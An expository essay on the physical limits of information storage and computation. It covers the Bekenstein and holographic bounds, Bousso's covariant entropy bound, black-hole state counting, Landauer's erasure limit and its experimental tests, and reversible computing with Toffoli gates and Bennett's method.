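For a device that someone might carry, the Bekenstein bound is more informative than the holographic bound. One kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so a one-kilogram device that fits within a radius of 10 centimetres can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, after dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 to convert entropy into bits. The holographic bound for the same sphere is about 7 × 10²⁵ times higher. That ratio equals the radius of the sphere divided by the radius of a one-kilogram black hole, so it measures how far the device is from collapsing into one.

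Neither calculation shows how to build such a memory. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd estimates the capacity of a specific system, one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre. To maximize storage, Lloyd imagines converting all the matter into radiation, which would have a temperature of about 590 million degrees and could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Adding other kinds of particle would raise the figure only slightly. Lloyd compares the contents of this memory to a thermonuclear explosion and doubts that anyone could build a container for it.

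| Store | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|
| One 25-terabyte hard drive (0.7 kg, 0.4 litres) | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| A black hole of 1 kg | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1 kg of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus | 10²⁵ |
| 1 kg turned into radiation, in one litre | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Bekenstein bound for 1 kg within a radius of 10 cm | 2.6 × 10⁴² |
| Holographic bound for a radius of 10 cm | 1.7 × 10⁶⁸ |
| Holographic bound for a radius of 1 m | 1.7 × 10⁷⁰ |

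The one-kilogram black hole ranks low in the table, even though black holes hold the most information for their surface area, because it is far smaller than a proton and has very little surface. Squeezing Lloyd's litre of radiation into a black hole would reduce its capacity by a factor of more than 10¹⁴, to roughly that of 190 hard drives.

Solid matter stores less information than Lloyd's radiation because nearly all its energy is in the mass of its nuclei, where it stores no information. Hard drives store even less because they use vast numbers of particles for each bit, which makes them reliable. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atoms, and Lloyd sees no physical reason why each one couldn't store a bit, since experimenters already store information on single atoms.

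Radiation in turn falls short of the Bekenstein bound by a factor of about 10¹¹. Light comes in packets called photons, which have less energy at longer wavelengths. The lowest-energy photon that fits in the sphere has a wavelength about as long as the sphere is wide, and a kilogram's worth of energy would be enough for roughly 10⁴¹ of them. But only a few distinct waves of that length fit inside, and adding more photons to the same few waves creates hardly any new arrangements. To store more information, the radiation has to spread over shorter waves, which are far more numerous but require more energy per photon. At Lloyd's temperature, a typical photon has some ten billion times as much energy as the lowest-energy one.

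More mass would not close the gap to the holographic bound. In *Dimensional Reduction in Quantum Gravity* (1993), 't Hooft calculated the most entropy that radiation could have without collapsing. The energy of the radiation grows as the volume times the fourth power of the temperature, and its entropy as the volume times the third power. To avoid collapse, the energy can grow only in proportion to the radius, so a larger ball of radiation has to be cooler. At the highest temperature this allows, the entropy grows as the three-quarters power of the area, while the holographic bound grows in proportion to the area. For a radius of one metre, light alone could hold roughly 10⁵² bits, compared with the 10⁷⁰ the bound allows. *Information, information processing and gravity* (2007) also gives the three-quarters power as the limit for matter that has not collapsed.

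A designer would therefore reach other limits long before the holographic bound. In *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems*, Bekenstein (2014) used ordinary thermodynamics and quantum mechanics to derive a limit on entropy per unit of energy that is usually much tighter than the 1981 bound. Storing a bit on every nucleus would hold about 35 billion times as much data per kilogram as today's drives, and Lloyd's radiation would hold two million times more than that. Neither improvement requires breaking the holographic bound. Proving the bound false would not give an agent more storage unless it also found something that holds more bits per joule than radiation does.

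### The holographic principle

The holographic bound limits how much information a region can hold. The holographic principle is the further claim that data on the region's boundary, with about one bit for each Planck area, can fully describe everything that happens inside. The principle implies the bound, but the bound could be true even if the principle were false.

Physicists would normally count the states of a region using quantum field theory, the standard theory of particles and forces. *Are Entropy Bounds Epistemic?* (2023) notes that this theory gives any region an infinite number of independently variable quantities. Dividing space into cells one Planck length across makes the number finite, but gravity rules out nearly all of the resulting states, as it did for the grid of particles described earlier. Bousso gives the example of a sphere with a radius of one centimetre, which contains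 about 10⁹⁹ cells. If each cell held as much energy as it could without becoming a tiny black hole, the sphere's mass would be about 10⁹⁹ in Planck units, but the most it can hold without collapsing into a larger black hole is 10³³.

One interpretation is that the extra states exist but nobody can use them without causing a collapse into a black hole. On this view the bound is a practical limit for anyone who stays outside. Bousso remarks that an agent willing to accept the collapse could use more states than the bound allows, but would have to jump into the black hole to check that it had worked. 't Hooft and Susskind took the more radical view that the extra states don't exist. If they are right, an agent has no extra states to use, even inside the black hole.

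The main argument for the radical view rests on the quantum-mechanical rule that distinct states of an isolated system stay distinct over time. Suppose that the region had as many states as its volume suggests, and that it then became a black hole, whose number of states depends only on its area. Many different starting states would have to end up as the same final state, which would break the rule. If the rule holds, the region never had the extra states.

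This argument fails if black holes destroy information, as Hawking claimed in 1976. 't Hooft acknowledged that quantum mechanics might break down at the Planck scale, but he preferred not to assume this because it would mean giving up everything we know about physics.

The argument also requires entropy to count the states that exist. *Holography as an Information Principle in Quantum Gravity* (2026) points out that if entropy only measured an observer's uncertainty, the area law would at most limit what we can know about a region. It would not limit the number of states a theory of quantum gravity may contain, so it would not support the holographic principle.

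Susskind tested whether a flat surface has enough room to record a three-dimensional world. He mapped each object to the point on a distant screen where a light ray from it arrives at a right angle. When one black hole is behind another, the nearer one's gravity bends the light from the farther one, so the farther one appears as a ring around the nearer one. Without this bending, both would map to the same patch of screen and exceed its capacity. Susskind showed that the bending always spreads the images out enough to keep the information density within one bit per Planck area.

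't Hooft concluded that if the boundary of a region describes everything inside it, extra room inside adds no states, and so no storage. This would hold even if space inside a small surface curved so strongly that a whole universe could fit there, which general relativity allows.

Physicists have one detailed example of the holographic principle. In the late 1990s, Juan Maldacena proposed that a particular theory with gravity is exactly equivalent to a theory without gravity on the boundary of the same space. The equivalence has been very influential, and Brown describes it as a theoretical laboratory for studying how gravity and quantum mechanics fit together. But Bousso cautions that it applies only to a narrow class of spacetimes. These have a negative cosmological constant, whereas the accelerating expansion of our universe points to a positive one.

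## Checking whether the holographic bound is proved and what it counts

The simplest version of the holographic bound, which limits the entropy in any region of space to a quarter of the region's surface area in Planck units, is false. Physicists have found several cases that break it. Raphael Bousso replaced it with a version that compares a surface's area with the entropy that certain light rays cross. His version has been much harder to break, but physicists have proved it only under restrictive conditions.

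### Where the volume version fails

The derivations from black holes assume that a region is roughly spherical, keeps its size and is not dominated by its own gravity. Bousso describes what can go wrong without these assumptions.

On large scales, matter and radiation fill the universe about evenly, so the entropy inside a sphere grows with its volume, which grows faster than its area. A large enough sphere must therefore contain more entropy than a quarter of its area. The radiation left over from the big bang has an entropy of about 1.5 billion per cubic metre. If we count only that radiation, the sphere needs a radius of about 2 × 10⁶⁰ metres, more than 10³³ times the radius of the observable universe. The pile of hard drives collapsed before its entropy could exceed a quarter of its area, but an expanding universe need not collapse.

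A dying star can also violate the volume version. After the star falls through its own horizon, its surface area keeps shrinking toward zero. Its entropy cannot decrease, so it eventually exceeds a quarter of that area. Observers outside see no violation, because the horizon they can observe is large enough to satisfy the bound.

A closed universe has a finite volume but no edge, just as the surface of a globe has a finite area but no edge. A tiny sphere drawn in an empty part of such a universe therefore bounds both the small region inside it and the rest of the universe outside. Shrinking the sphere makes its area as small as we like without changing the entropy of the stars outside.

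Even a jar of gas can violate the volume version of the bound, because relativity does not single out one correct definition of "now". A physicist may therefore describe different parts of the jar's surface at slightly different times. If these times zigzag between earlier and later around the surface, its area can be almost zero, yet the gas still has all its entropy.

An agent couldn't use any of these cases to get a better memory. But a law of nature can't have exceptions, so if there is a law here, it must be worded differently.

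### Following light rays instead

Bousso (1999) proposed the covariant entropy bound in *A Covariant Entropy Conjecture*. Observers who disagree about which events happen at the same time still agree about the paths of light rays, so the new version counts entropy along those paths, whether or not any light is present.

1. Choose any surface and call its area A.
2. Draw the paths of light rays that leave the surface at right angles. There are four sets of them, because rays can go to either side of the surface, and one can trace them forwards or backwards in time.
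3. Discard any set whose rays spread apart as they leave. At least two of the four sets always remain.
4. Follow each remaining ray until it starts to spread away from its neighbours, or until it reaches a singularity, where general relativity stops working. The rays together form a light-sheet.
5. The entropy of everything that crosses the light-sheet is at most A/4.

For a jar of gas, the rays cross all the gas as they converge on the centre, so the limit is the same as before. For a huge sphere in an expanding universe, the converging rays run backwards in time and reach the big bang before the centre, so they cross only an outer layer. Inside a collapsing star, the rays hit the singularity before crossing the whole star. In the closed universe, the converging rays go into the tiny sphere, not the rest of the universe.

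Bousso tested the covariant entropy bound in model universes and in collapsing matter, and found that matter could reach the bound but not exceed it. The bound also works the same way forwards and backwards in time, unlike the second law of thermodynamics. Bousso therefore concluded that the bound must reflect the number of states that exist, rather than a tendency of matter to become disordered.

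The 1999 proposal assumed that energy is never negative and never moves faster than light. With a supply of negative energy, someone could create any amount of ordinary matter, along with its entropy, without increasing the total energy. An agent trying to break the bound might therefore start by looking for negative energy, which quantum theory allows in small amounts.

### Buoyant boxes and extra kinds of particle

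The derivation of the older Bekenstein bound, 2π times a box's energy times its radius, involves lowering the box towards a black hole. William Unruh and Robert Wald objected to this step in the early 1980s. A box hanging just above a horizon is constantly accelerating away from the black hole, and quantum theory predicts that accelerating objects are surrounded by warm radiation. The radiation pushes the box up, so lowering it yields less work than Bekenstein assumed, and the box delivers more energy to the black hole. Unruh and Wald argued that this extra energy is enough to protect the second law, whether or not the Bekenstein bound is true.

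They had good reason to distrust the original argument, because it also leads to a false conclusion. If the box is very flat and hangs parallel to the horizon, its centre can get to within half the box's height of the horizon. The same steps then limit the entropy to π times the energy times the height of the box. As the height shrinks to zero, so does the limit, but a flat box can still hold entropy in waves that travel sideways. Bekenstein replied that buoyancy is needed to block the false conclusion for very flat boxes but is negligible for ordinary ones. When Bousso reviewed the dispute in 2002, physicists still disagreed about whether the second law requires the Bekenstein bound.

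Another objection is that the holographic bound would fail if nature had enough kinds of light particle. Each kind adds new arrangements, so a box of radiation could hold more entropy at the same energy. For a box the size of a proton, breaking the bound would take about 10⁴⁰ kinds, and Bousso considers 1,000 a generous estimate of the actual number. An agent can't change how many kinds exist, even if it discovers new ones.

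Wald showed that the second law does not rule out a world with so many kinds of particles. Black holes would radiate every kind at once and evaporate faster than they could form, so the argument that relies on turning the box into a black hole would not apply. Bousso replies that even black holes much larger than the Planck length would then be highly unstable, which seems less plausible than a modest number of kinds of particles. This reply rests on a judgement about plausibility and is not a proof.

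### Casini's derivation

Both disputes were hard to settle because nobody had precisely defined the entropy in a region. In quantum field theory, even empty space has fluctuations, and those just inside a boundary are correlated with those just outside. Describing only the inside leaves out these correlations, which makes the entropy infinite even when the region is empty.

In *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, Casini (2008) used a definition that Donald Marolf and colleagues had suggested a few years earlier. It subtracts the entropy of the empty region from the entropy of the same region with the object in it. The infinities cancel, leaving the entropy that the object adds. The bound then follows in a few steps, which are easiest to see with ordinary probabilities.

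1. Let *p* be the probabilities of the region's possible states when it contains the object, and *q* the probabilities when it is empty.
2. The relative entropy of *p* and *q* is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all the states. It measures how well experiments inside the region can distinguish the object from empty space. It is zero if *p* and *q* are the same, and mathematicians have proved that it is never negative.
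3. Define a quantity K for each state so that *q* is proportional to e^(−K). States that are unlikely in empty space have a high K.
4. Substituting this into the relative entropy gives ΔK − ΔS. Here ΔS is the entropy that the object adds, and ΔK is the amount by which it raises the average of K.
5. Since relative entropy is never negative, ΔS ≤ ΔK.
6. If the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, K is 2π times the energy times its distance from the boundary. An object of energy E at a distance R therefore has ΔK = 2πER, which is the Bekenstein bound.

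This derivation of the Bekenstein bound doesn't use black holes or the generalized second law. *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) concludes that the physics behind the bound is just quantum mechanics and special relativity. An agent who broke this version of the bound would therefore have refuted quantum mechanics or special relativity, the two best-tested theories in physics.

It also answers the objection about many kinds of particle. If a particle in the region could equally well be any of a million kinds, this seems to add a lot of entropy. But the fluctuations of empty space include all million kinds too, so an observer in the region finds it harder to tell the particle from the background. Casini calculated that as the number of kinds grows, ΔS levels off at the bound and never passes it.

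This precise version takes the familiar form of energy times size only for regions with simple shapes, and even then the number can change. For an object at the centre of a sphere, ΔK is about πER, half the usual 2πER. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) points out that both sides of Casini's inequality can be negative, which makes it awkward as a limit on storage, though David Blanco and Casini later found a version without this problem. Most importantly, the proof compares two states of the same region of space, and the comparison is no longer well defined if the object's gravity noticeably changes the region's shape. The proof therefore cannot support the step from the Bekenstein bound to the holographic bound, because that step applies the Bekenstein bound to objects about to collapse under their own gravity.

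### What the 2014 proof covers

In *Proof of a Quantum Bousso Bound*, Bousso, Casini and colleagues (2014) included gravity, but only where its effects are weak. They proved a stricter form of the covariant entropy bound, in which the entropy crossing a light-sheet is at most a quarter of the *decrease* in area from its start to its end.

The first half of the proof is Casini's inequality, ΔS ≤ ΔK, applied to the light-sheet. The second half uses the fact that matter bends light, so energy crossing the light-sheet pulls the rays together and reduces their area. This decrease, ΔA, is always at least 4ΔK. Therefore ΔS ≤ ΔK ≤ ΔA/4.

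The proof applies to particles that don't interact with each other, in gravity weak enough to bend the light rays only slightly. It allows negative energy, which makes light rays spread, so the rays must start out converging to keep from spreading later. This initial convergence shrinks their area enough for the bound to hold. At least under these conditions, then, small amounts of negative energy would not help an agent get around the bound.

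An apparent counterexample shows that the bound depends on how entropy is defined. A black hole slowly shrinks as it radiates. Suppose an agent drops in just enough matter to keep the horizon the same size. The horizon is then a light-sheet whose area does not decrease, so the bound allows no entropy to cross it, yet the agent seems able to drop in as much as it likes. Bousso and colleagues reply that if entropy is measured relative to empty space, the total that crosses the horizon is zero or negative, because the evaporation cancels the matter's contribution. For a star or a bucket of water, this definition gives the same entropy as the ordinary one, which counts against the suspicion that they chose it to save the bound.

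They suggest that the result should extend to interacting particles, and that one could handle strong gravity by cutting a light-sheet into short pieces and adding up their limits. Earlier proofs cover many situations with strong gravity, including collapsing stars, but they treat entropy as a fluid that flows smoothly through space. That approximation fails on small scales, where it would have to assign an entropy to, for example, a tenth of a photon. The 2014 paper says, "Fundamentally, the Covariant Entropy Bound is a conjecture," and a general proof may require a theory of quantum gravity.

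Other physicists have since looked for a more general principle. *A Quantum Focussing Conjecture* (2015) proposed a quantum version of the rule that matter makes light rays converge. This version would imply a quantum form of Bousso's bound. *On the Quantum Bousso Bound in JT gravity* (2023) proved such a bound in a simplified theory of gravity with only one dimension of space.

### Monsters and bags of gold

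General relativity permits objects with more entropy than a quarter of their surface area in Planck units. In *Black hole entropy, curved space and monsters*, Hsu and Reeb (2007) described "monsters", balls of matter in which every layer is just short of collapsing into a black hole. Gravity stretches the space inside such a ball, so its volume is far larger than that of a ball with the same surface area in flat space. The matter's negative gravitational energy nearly cancels the rest of its energy, so the ball seems to have an ordinary mass when measured from outside. The entropy increases without limit as the layers are brought closer to collapse, and the matter never has to be so dense that quantum gravity becomes important.

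To use a monster as a memory, an agent would first have to build one, a step that Rafael Sorkin, Wald and Zhen Jiu Zhang had already considered in 1981. It seems reasonable that nobody could place a layer of hot matter closer to the point of collapse than one wavelength of the waves that make it up. With that restriction, the entropy stays below the area. Hsu and Reeb (2009), in *Monsters, black holes and the statistical mechanics of gravity*, conclude that even an "arbitrarily advanced civilization" could not assemble a monster with more entropy than that. A monster that nobody had interfered with could only have come out of a white hole, a black hole running backwards in time.

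Quantum mechanics allows matter to jump, with a tiny probability, into any state with the same energy and charge. If monster states exist, ordinary matter could in principle enter one by chance.

Reading the data would still be a problem. A monster always collapses into a black hole, because only particles moving almost straight outwards can escape, and almost all of its particles are moving in other directions. An agent could try to make all the particles move outwards this way, but this rules out so many arrangements that the total entropy would be less than that of ordinary matter in flat space. According to Hsu and Reeb, outsiders therefore cannot access the extra states.

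Monsters break the volume version of the holographic bound but, as far as anyone can tell, not the covariant entropy bound. The earlier proofs that treat entropy as a fluid should apply to monsters, provided no sudden jumps in entropy develop as they collapse.

John Wheeler's "bags of gold" are an older example. *Microscopic Origin of the Entropy of Single-sided Black Holes* (2024) describes a bag of gold as an object that looks like an ordinary black hole from outside but has a universe behind its horizon. That universe can be arbitrarily large, and Hsu and Reeb show how to join several of them in a chain. Matter inside can be arranged in far more ways than the black hole's entropy allows. Either black holes have many more states than a quarter of their area implies, or it is wrong to count the arrangements as different states.

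### States that overlap

Recent work supports the view that the counting is wrong. In quantum mechanics, two states that look quite different can still overlap slightly, so no measurement can distinguish them with certainty. *Overcounting of interior excitations* (2020) proposed that the many states of a bag of gold overlap in this way and so are not independent.

One can draw any number of arrows on a sheet of paper, all pointing in different directions, but each is a combination of one pointing up and one pointing right, so the sheet has only two independent directions. Quantum states are like arrows in a space with an enormous number of dimensions, where huge numbers of arrows can be almost, but not exactly, at right angles. Storing information in a memory requires states that can be reliably told apart, so the memory's capacity depends on the number of independent directions, not the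 number of arrows.

Balasubramanian, Lawrence and colleagues calculated the overlaps in *Microscopic origin of the entropy of black holes in general relativity* (2022). They constructed an infinite family of black holes that look identical from outside but contain different shells of dust. They then used a standard approximation to quantum gravity that adds up contributions from many possible shapes of spacetime. Some of these shapes are wormholes connecting one black hole's interior to another's, and each gives a tiny overlap between states that would otherwise seem completely distinct. As one adds more states, the overlaps add up, and the number of independent states stops growing when it reaches exactly the number given by the black hole's entropy.

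This calculation used perfectly spherical shells, a very unusual arrangement for matter inside a black hole, and worked only in the limit of infinitely heavy shells. Bavaro, Magán and Martinek (2025), in *Quantum microstate counting from Brownian motion*, avoided both problems by filling the interiors with random, uneven matter, and got the same number of independent states. Their detailed calculation covers black holes near their maximum charge or spin, and they sketch how it would extend to others.

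If these calculations are right, an agent would gain no storage from a bag of gold, even by jumping into it. *Overcounting of interior excitations* suggests that a universe behind a horizon could contain many people, planets and stars and still be made from the black hole's limited number of states. It would seem to its inhabitants to have plenty of room, but careful measurements could reveal the shortage of states. The calculations assume that a complete theory of quantum gravity exists and that the approximation to it is accurate enough. Neither assumption can currently be tested by experiment.

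### Which kinds of information the Bekenstein bound limits

Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, tested whether the Bekenstein bound limits every kind of information, as people often say, by asking how much information one person could send to another. In their setup, Alice is at rest and sends signals to Bob, who is constantly accelerating. Bob can receive signals from only part of space, and the warm radiation that surrounds accelerating objects obscures some of the signals that reach him. Alice encodes each message in her choice of which kind of particle to send, out of several.

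The bound limits both ordinary bits and qubits, the units of quantum information. When the radiation is extremely hot, Bob receives less than one ordinary bit per signal, even if Alice can choose among a million kinds of particle.

Bob can receive more bits than the bound seems to allow if he and Alice already share entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated in a way that classical physics cannot reproduce. But Bob must store his half of these particles, and the calculation left out that memory. Including it raises the limit enough to cover the extra bits.

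Zero-bits are a more serious exception. They let Bob test whether Alice sent one particular quantum state of his choice, but not find out which state she sent. With 1,024 kinds of particle, Alice can send at least ten zero-bits per signal, however hot the radiation is. She can send more as the number of kinds grows, so no fixed limit based on energy and size could hold for zero-bits.

| What Alice sends | Only Bob confined to a region | Both confined |
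|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bits | Obeys the bound | Obeys the bound |
| Qubits | Obeys the bound | Obeys the bound |
| Ordinary bits, with shared entanglement | Exceeds it, unless the bound includes the entangled particles | Obeys the bound |
| Zero-bits | Exceeds it | Obeys the bound |

The exceptions disappear when Alice too can act only within a limited region and with limited energy. Hayden and Wang prove this using Blanco and Casini's version of the bound. A memory that an agent both writes and reads within a confined space is closer to this second case, so zero-bits are unlikely to be a way round the limit on storage. They are useful for some tasks in quantum communication, though, and the result shows that "information" is too vague a word for a limit. (Alice's signals in the first case also have an unrealistic feature at the edge of Bob's region. Hayden and Wang expect the result to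 survive without it, but have not proved this.)

### Does the covariant entropy bound limit what exists or what can be learned?

In *Are Entropy Bounds Epistemic?*, the philosopher Emily Adlam imagines an opaque sphere covered with lamps. The physics inside is unknown, and an observer outside can see only which lamps are on at each second. If there are a thousand lamps, the observer will naturally describe the inside with a thousand bits, however much is really there. Patterns over time might suggest that the inside holds more, such as a memory of earlier events, but the observer could also explain them by supposing that the laws inside depend on the past.

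Bousso's covariant entropy bound may be similar. A light-sheet that runs into the past from a closed surface covers roughly what someone could learn about the interior from the light that reaches the surface at one moment. If the number of bits that can pass through a surface at once is limited in proportion to its area, observers would arrive at the bound even if the interior had many more states. Some physicists, including Lee Smolin and Carlo Rovelli, similarly hold that a black hole's entropy describes only what outsiders can learn about it.

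If the bound limits how much information can exist in a region, no agent can store more there. If it only limits what can be learned through the region's surface at one moment, an agent might be able to get around it by slowly loading the region with more data than the bound allows and slowly reading it back. The agent would still have to keep the region from collapsing into a black hole, and no known kind of matter comes close to the bound without collapsing.

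The bound applies to every observer, and some physicists take this as a sign that it counts what exists, since no observer can find more states than there are. Adlam replies that every observer might face the same restriction on what they can find, but takes neither side. For black holes, the calculations of overlapping states make it more likely that the bound counts what exists, because they include different interiors and still find no extra independent states. They don't settle the question for regions in general.

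### How far the bound is established for a universe like ours

The most detailed support for the holographic principle comes from Maldacena's equivalence between theories with and without gravity, known as AdS/CFT. *Emergent Holographic Spacetime from Quantum Information* (2025) notes that nobody has a complete proof of the equivalence, and that extending it to other kinds of space is not straightforward.

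The difficulty is partly geometric. With a negative cosmological constant, space behaves like a box with a wall infinitely far away, and the theory without gravity is defined on that wall. Our universe's constant appears to be positive, and a universe with a positive constant and nothing else in it, called de Sitter space, has no such wall. An observer there is surrounded by a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach them. Balasubramanian and colleagues also assume a negative constant in their calculations, although the overlaps come from the interiors of black holes and might not depend on that assumption.

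*Holographic description of closed FRW cosmologies and time-dependent ER=EPR* (2024) explains that some proposed holographic descriptions of de Sitter space and closed universes start from the covariant entropy bound. These proposals could show that the bound fits into a consistent theory, but because they assume it, they can't be independent evidence that it is true. The proof in one-dimensional space is more useful here because it covers both positive and negative cosmological constants. Bavaro and colleagues also mention that physicists have begun to count the states of closed universes and de Sitter space with methods like those used for black holes, but this is at an early stage. None of this work proves the bound for a universe with three dimensions of space and the same contents as ours.

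For most practical purposes, an agent in our universe can rely on what has already been proved. Casini's derivation applies to a one-kilogram memory that fits in a hand, because the memory's gravity is extremely weak and the cosmological constant makes no measurable difference on that scale. The memory's limit of roughly 10⁴² bits is therefore about as secure as quantum mechanics and special relativity. The unproved part of the holographic bound concerns objects close to becoming black holes. An agent hoping to show that the bound is false would have to experiment on such objects and then get the results out.

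## Looking for ways round the limits on computing

A computer has to process information as well as store it, and this takes energy and time. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit always releases at least a certain amount of heat. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a physical system with little energy can change only slowly. But a computer can produce answers without erasing anything, and it can carry out many operations while its physical state changes very little, so neither result limits computing itself, though people often treat them as if they do.

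### The heat released by erasing a bit

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Vaccaro and Barnett (2010), in *Information erasure without an energy cost*, give a short derivation of the heat this releases. They consider a memory in surroundings at temperature T. Its two states, 0 and 1, have the same energy and are equally likely at the start.

1. Slowly raise the energy of state 1 while the memory exchanges heat with its surroundings. When state 1 is higher by E, the probability of finding the memory in it is e^(−E/kT) / (1 + e^(−E/kT)), the standard rule for anything in thermal equilibrium.
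2. Raising the energy by a further small amount dE takes work only if the memory is in state 1. The average work is therefore that probability times dE.
3. Continue until the memory is practically certain to be in state 0. Adding up the work from E = 0 upwards gives kT ln 2.
4. Disconnect the memory from its surroundings and lower state 1 again. This takes no work, because the memory isn't in that state.

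The memory has the same energy at the end as at the start, so all the work has gone into the surroundings as heat. This heat, called the Landauer limit, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room.

No other procedure can do better if the second law of thermodynamics holds. Erasing an unknown bit lowers its entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. At temperature T, this means releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat. Lloyd explains this through the laws of motion, which never turn two distinct states into one. The information in an erased bit must therefore move elsewhere, usually into the random motion of molecules.

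Since the limit is proportional to temperature, an agent might hope to save energy by cooling its computer. But a refrigerator needs work to pump the heat out, which brings the total back to at least kT ln 2 at the temperature of the surroundings. (Waiting for the whole universe to cool would avoid this problem.)

### Testing the limit

For half a century nobody could measure such small amounts of heat. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, made a one-bit memory from a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. A laser switching rapidly between two points created two traps, and the bead's position counted as 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right. With the laser at full power, the bead would have stayed in one trap for about 3,000 seconds before jumping to the other by chance.

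To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead to the right by moving its container, and turned the laser back up. The bead ended in the right-hand trap in up to about 95 per cent of runs, wherever it had started. They calculated the heat from film of the bead's movements and averaged it over more than 600 cycles. The slower the erasure, the closer the average came to the Landauer limit. In single runs the bead sometimes released less heat than the limit, or even absorbed heat, because water molecules jostle it at random.

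The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is lower if the erasure sometimes fails. If the procedure succeeds with probability r, the minimum is kT [ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln (1 − r)]. At a success rate of 90 per cent, this is about half the full Landauer limit, so anyone who claims to have beaten the limit needs to report how often the erasure worked.

Later experiments used other kinds of memory. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes a trap that tracks a particle and pushes it as though it were in one of two wells. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) reports that the principle also holds for a single trapped ion, once quantum information is taken into account.

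Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) describe the most recent test in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*. They used a tiny springy beam that vibrates about 1,000 times a second. They had already shown that erasing a bit slowly, over roughly a fifth of a second, comes within 1 per cent of the Landauer limit. Faster erasure takes more work. According to their fit, an erasure lasting ten vibrations takes about 1.1 kT, compared with 0.69 kT at the limit. For erasures as short as one vibration, they trained a neural network to find better procedures, which needed about a quarter of the work of the original method. These procedures still needed more work than the limit, partly because the beam has no time to shed heat and warms up.

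Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, tested a more general relation between entropy and heat. They prepared two parallel clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms, abruptly separated them with a barrier, and tracked the difference between the clouds for up to 65 thousandths of a second. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its surroundings. The changes in entropy, energy and correlations between the two parts matched the predictions of quantum field theory. The experimenters didn't erase a bit, so their results support the theory behind the Landauer limit but don't test the limit itself.

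The heat measured in these erasure experiments is only the heat released by the memory itself. Bérut and colleagues' laser had a power of at least 15 milliwatts, so the energy it emitted over a 30-second cycle was more than 10²⁰ times the Landauer limit. Building a complete machine that runs close to the limit would be much harder than building a memory that does.

### Getting an answer without erasing anything

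In the 1950s, according to Lloyd, the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must release kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must release this heat. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, because anyone who sees the output knows the input.

An AND gate loses information. It outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. If the inputs are random, the gate loses about 1.2 bits on average, so it must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

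The Toffoli gate can compute AND reversibly. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two.

| Bits going in | Bits coming out | Third bit out (the AND) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

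No two rows of the Toffoli gate's truth table have the same output, so the inputs can always be recovered, and applying the gate a second time restores them. Toffoli gates alone can perform any ordinary computation.

The difficulty is that reversible gates leave a lot of clutter. A program with a billion AND gates would need a billion bits set to 0 in advance and would fill them with intermediate results. Erasing those results would release the heat that the reversible gates had saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way to clear them without erasing:

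1. Run the program forwards with reversible gates, keeping every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory. This is reversible, because subtracting the original from the copy makes the memory blank again.
3. Run the program backwards, so that each gate undoes its own work and the intermediate bits return to 0.

The computer now holds the input, the answer and a clean workspace. The Landauer limit still holds, but it doesn't apply to any of the steps because the computer hasn't erased anything.

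### What reversible computing costs

Running the program backwards roughly doubles the computing time, and the intermediate results can take a huge amount of memory. Bennett later showed how to reduce the memory by dividing the program into segments and saving the computer's state at the end of some of them. When a saved state is no longer needed, the computer clears it by running backwards. With 1,024 segments, the computer needs to hold only 11 saved states at a time, but it must run segments about 59,000 times.

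Reversible computers also tend to be slow. Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2003) describes machines whose parts drift at random, with a weak push in the right direction. The heat per step is proportional to the push, so it approaches zero only as the machine slows to a stop. The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA works roughly this way. Another design computes with colliding billiard balls and could in theory run at full speed without releasing heat, but only if completely isolated from outside disturbances. Anders Sandberg said on Clearer Thinking that real reversible gates need to be very cold or run slowly, so an agent that needs results quickly may have to use some irreversible ones.

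Errors mean that even a reversible computer must eventually erase information. If a cosmic ray flips a bit, the computer can correct the mistake, but it is left with a record of an unpredictable event. Running the program backwards can't clear that record, because the program didn't produce it. The computer can store such records until its memory is full. It then has to erase them, which dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit.

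The minimum heat released by error correction depends on the number of errors, not the number of operations. A computer at 300 kelvin that had to erase a million error bits a second would need to release only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts. Quantum computers may have to release more heat per error because of correlations between the bits and their surroundings, according to *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle*. Sandberg expects error correction to use more energy than any other part of computing in the long run, even if everything else is reversible. In the early 2000s, Bennett wrote that the study of error correction's minimum heat seemed to be at an early stage.

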